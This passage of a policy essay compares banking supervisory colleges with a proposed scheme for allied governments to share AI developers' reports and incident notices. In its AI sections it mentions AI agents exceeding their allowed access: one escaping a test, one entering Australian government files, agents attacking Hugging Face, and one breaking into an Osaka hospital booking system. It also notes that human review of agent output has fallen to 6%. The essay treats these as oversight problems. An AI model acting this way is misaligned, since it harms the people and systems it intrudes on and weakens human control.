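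The protection covers only privilege under US federal or state law. If someone sued the bank in London, an English court would apply its own rules. The bank's lawyers would also have to consider whether the section covers a memo that the bank gave only to the Fed and the Fed then sent to London. The section protects a submission by "any person", but it does not expressly mention onward sharing by the agency.

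Which bodies Congress lists also matters. When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau after the 2008 crisis, it did not add the bureau to the list. In January 2012 the bureau told the banks it supervised that they need not fear losing privilege, but this did not satisfy them or their lawyers, according to Lathrop GPM's *Commercial Financial Services Brief*. The bureau then issued a formal rule. The banks had reason to be cautious, because courts decide whether privilege survives and need not accept an agency's promise.

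### What role the bank's consent plays

Under section 3109, the Fed decides whether disclosure is appropriate, and the section does not require it to consult the bank, notify it or get a waiver from it. The merger authorities, by contrast, depend on companies to waive confidentiality.

The bank knows roughly who may be reading about it, because the Committee tells home supervisors to inform the bank of the college's structure and members. The college may invite the bank's managers to some meetings to discuss strategy and risks, and supervisors agree on the feedback they will give the bank. But the managers do not attend every discussion, and they can't stop the Fed from showing the British supervisor a critical assessment.

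Banks have practical reasons to accept this. Each supervisor can usually demand information from the part of the bank in its own country, so a college seldom gives a host supervisor its first access to the bank's secrets. If the managers in Lisbon could not provide information about the whole group, the Portuguese supervisor could ask the Fed for it. The Fed can also combine the college's requests so the bank does not have to answer the same question several times.

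Supervisors start sharing information before a bank opens a foreign subsidiary, when the bank is in a weak position to object because it wants a licence. Under the model terms, the Portuguese supervisor would tell the Fed that the bank had applied for a licence, and the Fed would say on request whether the bank broadly complied with American law. The two would also compare what they knew about the subsidiary's proposed directors, where their laws allowed it.

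### Why a supervisor might still keep quiet

Under section 3109, agencies "may" disclose information, but an unwilling supervisor cannot be made to share it. Economists have tried to explain when supervisors would rather not share. *Cooperation in international banking supervision*, by Holthausen and Rønde, models two national authorities supervising a multinational bank. Each has information that the other lacks and cares only about its own country's welfare.

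The authorities communicate by what economists call cheap talk, in which each side can send any message freely and the other cannot verify it. If the two countries' interests match perfectly, each authority can believe what the other says. Otherwise each has a reason to distort what it reports, and they cannot reach the best decision about whether to close the bank. Their decisions improve as their interests become more closely aligned.

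A later version by Rønde and Holthausen finds that the authorities sometimes close a bank that should stay open and sometimes keep one open that they should close. The bank can also escape closure by choosing where to invest. It might, for instance, arrange its business so that the authority with the power to close it would see little benefit in doing so.

#### A worked example

Suppose a home authority discovers a large loss at a parent bank, and the host authority of its foreign subsidiary does not know about it. The subsidiary has €4 billion in spare cash. The parent has a 30% chance of failing if it can use that cash and a 60% chance if it can't. Its failure would cost the home country €20 billion. It would cost the host country €1 billion if the cash were still in the subsidiary and €5 billion if the parent had taken it.

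If the home authority says nothing, the cash moves to the parent. The home country's expected loss is 30% of €20 billion, or €6 billion, and the host country's is 30% of €5 billion, or €1.5 billion.

If the home authority warns the host, the host can order the subsidiary to keep its cash in the country (ring-fencing). This makes the parent more likely to fail but reduces the host's loss if it does. The host then has a 60% chance of losing €1 billion, an expected loss of €0.6 billion, which is low enough to give it reason to ring-fence. The home country's expected loss doubles to €12 billion. By hiding the bad news, the home authority therefore reduces its own country's expected loss by €6 billion and increases the host's by €0.9 billion.

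| What the home authority does | Does the cash move? | Home country's expected loss | Host country's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | Yes | €6 billion | €1.5 billion |
| Warns the host, which ring-fences | No | €12 billion | €0.6 billion |
| Warns the host, having promised earlier to repay the cash | Yes | €7.2 billion | €0.3 billion |

With these numbers, the two countries together expect to lose less when the home authority keeps quiet (€7.5 billion) than when it tells the truth (€12.6 billion), so secrecy isn't always worse overall. But the host bears a risk that nobody has told it about, and it will learn to expect the home authority to keep quiet.

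The host knows that the home authority would call the bank healthy whether or not it was, so the reassurance carries no information. Suppose that ring-fencing a healthy bank would cost the host country €0.1 billion in lost business. The host would do better to ring-fence as soon as it thought there was more than a 10% chance that the bank was in trouble. A sound bank could therefore lose the use of its own cash because its home authority could not credibly vouch for it.

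In the last row of the table, the home government solves this problem by promising, before any trouble begins, to repay the €4 billion if the parent fails. The host can then leave the cash alone, because its expected loss is only €0.3 billion. The home country expects to lose 30% of €24 billion, or €7.2 billion, whether or not it speaks up, because the promise applies either way. It therefore gains nothing by hiding the loss.

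D'Hulster (2011), in the World Bank paper *Cross border banking supervision*, reached much the same conclusion about real supervisors. She found that if authorities have not agreed in advance how to handle a failure and divide the cost, their conflicts grow as the bank weakens, and cooperation breaks down. In her view, governments therefore need to change how they divide responsibilities, not just improve practices in colleges, so that supervisors have good reasons to share information at every stage.

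The example leaves out reputation. A home authority that deceives a host over one bank may get less help with the next, and the Basel Committee puts great weight on the trust that supervisors build through routine work. Concern for their reputation probably keeps supervisors fairly honest about ordinary problems, but it restrains them less when one failure could cost the country €20 billion, because no future favour from the host is likely to be worth that much.

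Hosts can also hold back information. A host authority that finds losses at a subsidiary and fears the parent will abandon it might delay telling the home authority while looking for a local buyer for the subsidiary.

### How cooperation performs in calm times

The best statistical evidence comes from *The Economics of Supranational Bank Supervision* (Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner, 2023), which tracks supervisory agreements across all 4,278 possible pairs of 93 countries from 1995 to 2013. Countries were more likely to cooperate when their banking systems were closely linked, so that a failure in one could hurt the other, and less likely when the countries differed a lot.

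Cross-border banks were more stable when their supervisors cooperated more, but only if the banks were relatively small, according to a summary by Beck (2025), one of the three economists. The improvement came mainly from safer assets rather than higher capital. This fits the idea that sharing information was responsible, because foreign supervisors struggle to judge the quality of a bank's loans from a distance. Cooperation also worked better where supervisors were stricter and already had better information.

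This evidence is helpful but indirect. The agreements ranged from simple information sharing to a common supervisor, so the result does not isolate the effect of colleges. It also does not prove that cooperation made the banks safer, since countries that sign such agreements may also supervise their banks better in other ways.

The lack of a benefit for the largest banks is a serious limitation, because their failure would do the most harm. These banks may be too complex for supervisors to follow, or may expect governments to rescue them. They can also move risk elsewhere. A second study by the same economists covered banking groups in 47 home and 116 host countries between 1995 and 2019. When a bank's home supervisor cooperated more closely with some host countries, the bank's subsidiaries in other host countries lent more and became more likely to default.

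In the earlier example, closer cooperation between the Fed and the British supervisor might therefore lead the American bank to take more risk in Lisbon. The effect was smaller where the neglected host supervised strictly or also cooperated with the home country. That host also benefited in some ways, because firms there got better loan terms and the extra lending tended to go to stronger firms.

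Small host countries have the most to gain from a seat in a college and the least to offer the other members. In 2017 UniCredit, an Italian bank, held 24% of the market in Bosnia and Herzegovina, but its subsidiary there made up only 0.4% of the group's balance sheet. The subsidiary's failure could have been disastrous for Bosnia but would have mattered little to Italy. Beck writes that small countries often ring-fence such a subsidiary's capital and liquidity, which protects them but reduces the benefits of having an international bank.

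The Basel Committee's own checks are more encouraging, but they rely on supervisors' accounts of their own practices. In surveys in 2011 and 2012, supervisors reported that several colleges shared key information such as risk assessments, strategic plans, stress-test results and capital plans. Such surveys can show that supervisors shared documents, but they are unlikely to reveal what a supervisor withheld. The Committee was still monitoring colleges when it issued a progress report in July 2015, according to Open Risk Manual's *BCBS D329*.

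### What happens in a crisis

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) is an early example of the limits of supervisory colleges. It was incorporated in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands but ran much of its business from London, so no single authority could easily see the whole group. Supervisors set up a college for it in the late 1980s, before colleges were common, and regulators closed the bank in July 1991. A college can share only what its members know, and a bank determined to deceive them can split a fraud between countries. The case therefore supports giving one authority a full view of the group as much as it supports better exchange between several authorities.

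The 2008 crisis tested this cooperation much more broadly. Beck explains that cooperation through memoranda and colleges did not cover managing a bank's failure, so each country dealt with the parts of the bank on its own territory. Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England, observed that international banks live globally but die nationally. Calzolari, Colliard and Loranth (2019) point out that Dexia had supervisors in Belgium, France, Luxembourg and the Netherlands and still failed catastrophically.

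D'Hulster (2012), in *Cross-border banking supervision*, wrote that the crisis confirmed supervisors ignore how their decisions affect financial stability in other countries. An earlier study that Beck describes gives some statistical support. It used the price of insurance against a bank's default on the day supervisors intervened to measure how late they acted. A higher price meant they had waited until the bank was in worse shape.

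In one study, supervisors intervened later when more of a bank's assets and deposits, and fewer of its shareholders, were abroad. This is consistent with national self-interest. If a weak bank keeps going, its shareholders may gain, but its depositors and borrowers suffer if it eventually fails. A supervisor whose country has most of the shareholders and few of the depositors therefore has a reason to wait. The study measured decisions to intervene, not information sharing, but a supervisor that wants to wait also has a reason to withhold information that would alarm the other supervisors.

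Colleges in Europe did better in the next few years. The Vienna Initiative, a forum on banking in emerging Europe, reported in an October 2012 paper that they had made important progress during a stress test and a recapitalisation exercise that ended that June. Members discussed plans even where they had clear conflicts of interest. The European Banking Authority, an EU agency, had intervened formally and informally and earned respect for it. An outside body with some authority may have helped supervisors keep talking, but it worked within binding EU rules, and most colleges lack such rules.

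#### Crisis management groups

After 2008, governments created crisis management groups for the largest banks, separate from the colleges that handle banks operating normally. A crisis group plans what to do if the bank can no longer survive, including how to keep essential services running and which authority will act. It includes other authorities that would have to manage a failure, such as those with the power to wind up a bank. Where no crisis group exists, the Basel Committee expects the college to prepare a plan.

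The home supervisor decides when a bank's problems are serious enough to move from the college to the crisis group, and the Committee admits that the right moment is not always clear. This arrangement is awkward because, in theory, the home supervisor has the most reason to delay.

Host supervisors outside the crisis group are in the weakest position. The home supervisor should brief those whose countries the bank's failure could seriously affect and, where possible, describe the main parts of the plan. But the Committee recognises that the law may prevent a home supervisor from sharing information during a crisis. Groups for banks from emerging economies have also been slow to develop, and the World Bank has described them as largely "in their infancy".

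Customer withdrawals from Credit Suisse in March 2023 tested these preparations. Regulators considered the bank important to the global financial system, so authorities had planned for its failure. The Swiss government arranged for UBS to take over the bank and announced the deal on 19 March. It did not use the resolution plan, under which the authorities would have imposed losses on bondholders and restructured the bank.

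The takeover does not show how candid the Swiss authorities were with foreign supervisors or how early they warned them. But Switzerland supported the deal with public guarantees and emergency central bank loans, which gave host countries less reason to ring-fence local assets. This is consistent with D'Hulster's argument that cooperation depends on who will bear the losses. Swiss ministers made that decision over a weekend, however, and a host supervisor could not have counted on it a month earlier.

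## What arrangement would suit AI developers?

The most promising arrangement is a small college for each developer, in which two or three allied institutes would read the developer's reports at the home government's premises. Other allies would get summaries. But the US government could close such a college at any time, so allies also need laws that make developers report serious incidents to them directly.

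Governments have not publicly tried a college for AI, so the case for one rests on the analogy with banking. There is more evidence on direct filing, because the European Union already requires reports from the developers of the most capable models. But those reports go from a company to a government, so they are not evidence about how governments would share them with each other.

### Proposals that borrow from finance

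Much of the writing that applies bank supervision to AI is about how a government should supervise its own companies. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* describes supervision as combining powers to gather information with wide discretion for the officials who use them. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds that such regimes are built on periodic reports. Discretion matters because it lets officials ask about an odd figure in a report, which an office that only collects forms can't do.

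*Who Can Say No?* (2026) follows the banking model most closely. Its supervisor would work inside the company and, like a bank supervisor, have escalating powers, from sending a stern letter to withdrawing the licence. The paper proposes to set this up by contract, whereas banks are supervised under law. Such a contract could also name the allied institutes that the supervisor may brief, which would settle at the start whether the developer consents.

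Other proposals are international. *From principles to practice* argues that countries should coordinate their supervision of large language models. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the national institutes will have to set up secure systems for sharing information, and companies should welcome this because they want the institutes' demands to be consistent. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) proposes sorting early signs of dangerous capabilities into zones, and cites the memoranda under which British and European banking authorities exchange information.

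*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) discusses bodies such as the Financial Action Task Force, which monitors whether countries follow good practice in regulation. A similar body could check how well each government protects developers' reports. That would help a college, because a developer such as OpenAI cannot realistically inspect an Australian ministry's security itself.

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which is funded by the brokerage industry and regulates brokers under US government oversight. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reported that developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Sam Altman of OpenAI had called for a similar US-led international forum. Hassabis's plan is about model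 access, and critics objected that it might let the US government switch models off. But a body that already had developers' trust and funding could one day provide the staff for a college.

### Where the banking model breaks

| Feature of a banking college | Nearest AI counterpart | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Home supervisor can demand information from the whole bank | CAISI, which relies on voluntary agreements | Poor, unless Congress creates a duty to report |
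| Host supervisor can restrict the local subsidiary | Allied institutes, which mostly have no such power | Poor, except in the EU |
| Core group, with a wider group outside it | A few institutes, with the rest of the Network outside | Good |
| A law lets supervisors share without the bank's consent | A standing waiver from the developer | Fair, while the developer is willing |
| Members compare risks using common methods | The Network's work on evaluation | Good for test results, poor for figures on research |

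A host supervisor that learns a parent bank is in trouble can ring-fence the local subsidiary. If AISI learned that OpenAI's staff had stopped checking most of what their research agents produced, it could not order the company to do anything. The British government could stop buying OpenAI's products, but the research would continue in California, and an agent that escaped from a test there could still get into a British hospital's computer systems. As the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out, the majority of the most advanced models come from American and Chinese firms beyond the reach of UK law.

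Few countries have an AI supervisor. The same House of Commons committee stresses that AISI is not a regulator. According to Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*, the government responded to a different parliamentary committee in late November 2026 without committing to an AI bill or a statutory oversight body. A college would therefore consist largely of testers without regulatory powers. Developers might talk to them more freely for that reason, but the testers could do little with a worrying answer except pass it to ministers.

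Broad powers don't guarantee effective supervision either. *Who Can Say No?* cites the Swiss supervisor, which had broad powers over Credit Suisse, used many of them and voiced concerns for years, but never took the most drastic step before the bank collapsed.

The third difference between banks and AI developers is how lasting the damage from a leak can be. News that a bank is weak can start a run, but a central bank can lend it money, and the leaked figures are soon out of date. If one of OpenAI's training methods leaks, nobody can make it secret again, and it stays useful to competitors until the whole field has moved past it, which may take years.

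As in banking, the home authority is tempted to keep bad news to itself. In AI, though, the ally would have to make the promise that encourages disclosure. Washington might hesitate to tell Britain about an incident if it expected ministers to ban an American product straight away. Britain could promise to use any notice for repairs first, and to consult the United States before restricting the product unless people were in immediate danger.

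A college for one company would also miss patterns across companies, such as the run of break-ins in the summer of 2026. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes an early-warning system for frontier AI. Its title comes from the branch of financial regulation that covers the whole system instead of single banks. The chair of several colleges could find some of these patterns by comparing incidents, with the companies' permission.

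### A college for OpenAI

If the US government set up a college for OpenAI, CAISI would chair it because it would most likely be the first to receive the company's reports. AISI would join the core because it has years of experience testing OpenAI's models and about eight times CAISI's budget. Australia's institute might take the other seat. It is new, but an OpenAI agent has already entered Australian government files, and Australia and the United States both belong to Five Eyes, which would make it easier to handle anything the United States classified.

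The Network's other seven members would form the wider group and receive summaries. The EU's AI Office would be among them, because it can fine OpenAI and demand information itself.

The full report would stay in a reading room at CAISI, with perhaps a second room on American premises in London. British and Australian analysts could run calculations on a computer in the room and take away their results once an official had checked them for secrets, but they could not take away copies of the report. Export controls would still apply to what they read. Before admitting the analysts, CAISI would also need either a standing waiver from OpenAI or a new law like the one that lets American bank supervisors share information.

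CAISI would tell OpenAI who the college's members were and keep a log of who read what. If it withheld pages, it would describe them well enough for AISI to know what kind of material was missing. AISI would serve as deputy chair, with the right to call a meeting. Otherwise the college would stop whenever CAISI lost interest or the White House told it to stop.

#### One quarterly report

Imagine that OpenAI files a report on 15 January. In it, the company discloses that agents working on their own used 45% of its research computing power in the last quarter, up from 30% in the one before, and that it reviews 20% of their output. An annex describes how it trains the agents.

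CAISI tells the core within two days that the report has arrived and sends a list of contents. In the second week, an AISI analyst in London reads it and wonders whether the 20% includes reviews by another AI system. CAISI asks OpenAI, which replies that it does and that people look at only 6% of the output. Nobody has lied, but the corrected figure gives a very different idea of how much control people have.

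The analyst did not need the annex for this, so CAISI never opened it to the visitors. By mid-February the core agrees on a two-page summary for the wider group. It gives the trend in computing power, the 6% and the core's view of how reliable the numbers are. If AISI and CAISI disagree about what the trend means, the summary includes both opinions, since a vague compromise would not help a reader in Tokyo. OpenAI has a week to point out trade secrets in the draft but cannot change the conclusions.

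Japan's institute learns about the change a month after CAISI. That is quick enough for planning staff and safeguards.

#### One urgent incident

If OpenAI discovered that an agent in a training run had entered the booking system of a hospital group in Osaka, Japan would have to wait for a summary under the normal procedure, because it is in the wider group of allied governments.

The crisis procedure has to reverse that order. OpenAI stops the agent and, within 24 hours of the discovery, sends a short notice to CAISI and Japan's institute at the same time. The notice identifies the system and the dates, lists the traces the agent left in the logs and states whether the agent has stopped. It leaves out how OpenAI trained the agent, which would not help the hospital find out what happened. CAISI can add information but cannot hold the notice back.

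If CAISI finds that American hospitals use the same booking software, it could reasonably ask the core to wait a few days before warning everyone else, while the supplier prepares a repair. Osaka would already know of the flaw, but each additional reader of the warning might tip off an attacker.

Any core member, or the country affected, could start the crisis procedure, whereas in a banking college the home authority alone decides when a crisis has begun. The deadlines would then apply automatically, so that action would not depend on anyone's courage.

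Pending American legislation would not be fast enough. The AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to report to the Commerce Department, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. It would let agencies pass reports to US intelligence and law enforcement, but that would not help organizations in allied countries, such as a hospital in Osaka. The bill does cover evidence that a model can speed up the development of more powerful AI without human help, which is some of what belongs in a development report.

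### Direct filing

An ally can also bypass the American government and require the report under its own law. The EU has gone furthest. CSET explains that Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Most of the detail is in the safety chapter of a voluntary code drawn up for the purpose, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). A company that follows the code can expect regulators to assume that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

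Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before they place a model on the EU market. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* says the report describes how the company identified and analysed the model's systemic risks (those large enough to affect society widely) and what it did about them. This overlaps with a development report, but it covers the risks of one model about to go on sale, and allied governments also want to know how the company's research is changing between releases.

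The incident rules would be a good template for a college. A developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and up to 15 days for other incidents. The report must cover the harm, the people affected, the chain of events and the root cause, with an update every four weeks and a final version within 60 days of the incident's resolution, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* indicates that OpenAI has already used the Act to notify the EU of the Hugging Face attack, so at least one incident report from an American developer has reached an allied authority without passing through Washington.

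The Act may have a large gap for unreleased models, because its definition leaves out models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), argues that it is therefore debatable whether the safety duties apply to a model still in internal testing, like the ones that attacked Hugging Face. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. If they do not, the EU gets its information late, and it may never hear about a model that a developer uses only for its own research.

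#### The Commission's requests of August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 and used it within the month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests for information. The first went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and training data. The second concerned safety and security. The Commission has not named the companies that received the second set, but Virkkunen confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

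She told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission did not send a request to every developer, because it had already been in close contact with some. By 11 October it was reviewing the replies.

Companies must answer accurately or risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can test the model itself and, in serious cases, restrict its availability in the EU. These powers are equivalent to those a host supervisor has over a local branch, and Britain has nothing like them.

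#### What Britain is considering

Britain's plans are much less certain. On 12 October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the government would amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal with AI threats. The changes would include "identifying and reporting on serious incidents and near misses", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the government was only considering a reporting duty. She thought the duty might apply to operators of essential services and not to AI companies (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

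A hospital that must report an attack within 24 hours can tell the government what it saw without a developer's agreement. But it cannot report an intrusion it has not noticed, and it does not know what happened in the developer's laboratory. Requiring victims to report would therefore help most after the developer had warned them.

The Commons committee went further in November and called for mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses, and for a regulator separate from AISI with power to pause risky training as well as releases, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies* says the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has proposed emergency powers to obtain information from AI companies and direct their actions in a crisis. Such powers would work better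 against a company with staff and customers in Britain than against one that could leave the country.

For now the British government relies on asking developers for information. In late November Prime Minister Andy Burnham pressed the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on what they were seeing in their own research, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He also wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, under which developers would report incidents quickly. A British prime minister can get such conversations at short notice, but most allied governments can't, and nobody can audit what is said in them.

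#### Independence and its price

Direct filing gives an ally some independence. Developers could comply with the White House's request to keep models from AISI because British law did not require them to share the models. A British filing duty would make it harder for companies to accept a similar request about reports. Oxford Martin School's *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* discusses this idea of shaping international practice through national law, though it also says AISI's cooperative approach has worked well so far.

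The independence has limits. If the US government banned the export of a technical report, OpenAI would face an American penalty for filing it with Britain and a British penalty for not filing it. Incident notices would seldom cause this conflict.

Direct filing also creates a lot of paperwork. Three US states have frontier safety laws, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, and the EU has its own. If each of the Network's ten members required a quarterly report using its own definitions, OpenAI would have to write 40 reports a year, and its safety staff would have less time for other work. A common template would remove most of the duplicate reporting.

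Protection would still be uneven, because each country would apply its own secrecy law to its copy. Countries also differ in what they can demand. OpenAI will accept many demands to sell in the EU, but it might leave Kenya rather than file there. Small allies therefore have a better chance of getting reports through a college, while the EU and perhaps Britain can insist on receiving their own.

### How much risk each reader adds

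Suppose again, purely for illustration, that each government with a copy has a 2% chance a year of leaking it, independently of the others. The chance that *n* governments all keep the secret for a year is 0.98ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That is 2% with one government, about 10% with five and about 18% with ten.

The last column of the table shows how a reading room would change the total risk. It assumes that CAISI keeps the only copy, still with a 2% risk, and that each visiting government adds 0.5% through what its officials write down or remember.

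| Governments with access | Each keeps a copy | One copy and a reading room |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 6.3% |

The risk also builds up over time. On these assumptions, five copies kept for five years have about a 40% chance of leaking, so a rule that members destroy old copies is worth having.

If governments kept their copies on one shared system, the risks would no longer be independent. A single break-in could expose the report regardless of how many members had accounts, so going from five members to ten might add little risk. But a system holding several developers' secrets is a much more attractive target than one ministry's safe, and the risk of theft from it could be well above 2%. Storing summaries on it but not research methods would limit the damage.

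A second reviewer, however, could catch mistakes that the first missed. Suppose that one quarterly report in ten contains a serious mistake, that CAISI catches 60% of these mistakes, and that AISI would catch 60% of the rest. AISI would then catch one extra mistake roughly every ten years. Giving AISI a copy would add about one leak every 50 years, and letting it use the reading room would add about one every 200 years. A leak would therefore have to do about five times as much harm as a missed mistake to justify refusing AISI a copy, and about 20 times as much to justify keeping it out of the reading room.

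These numbers are invented too, and AISI would catch fewer extra mistakes if its analysts thought exactly like CAISI's. But the numbers help separate the cases. Leaking a core training method could easily do five times the harm of an unnoticed error, so nobody should circulate copies of the method. It is hard to imagine a leaked incident notice doing that much harm after the developer has fixed the weakness.

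Earlier warning is valuable in itself because it gives governments time to fix weaknesses before a model is released. Britain's central monitoring service has cut the time the government takes to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight, according to Infosecurity Magazine. If a college told AISI three weeks before release that a new model could break into a common email server, and a fix existed, ministries could install it before the release. At the old speed, they would have installed it about a month after. Hospitals and small companies may well still be that slow, which is a reason to send them the warning too.

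### Would sharing help allied competitors?

American developers may object that a college would give their methods to rivals in friendly countries. Canada has invested in Cohere, France is home to Mistral, and officials everywhere want a successful AI company of their own. An analyst who reads how OpenAI trains its research agents will still know it after she leaves, even if she takes no notes and means to keep her promise.

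This is a good argument against sharing methods, and the college for OpenAI mostly doesn't share them. The core reads figures, test results and accounts of incidents, and the annex on training stays closed unless a particular danger requires opening it. In that case, CAISI could answer the visitors' questions about the method without showing them the pages. It could also ask OpenAI to choose one analyst it trusted from AISI's list.

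Members could add a conflict-of-interest rule that bars people who read the reports from advising their government on investments in AI companies, and from joining a competitor for a year or two afterwards. An institute would lose some good candidates under this rule, since many of the people able to understand these reports hope to work for a developer.

The objection is weaker for the other contents. A rival could copy little from the 45% figure. If OpenAI still preferred to keep the exact figure from a government with a stake in a competitor, CAISI could give that government a range, such as "between 40% and 50%". Concern about competitors is no reason to withhold a notice that one of OpenAI's agents is inside a government's own network.
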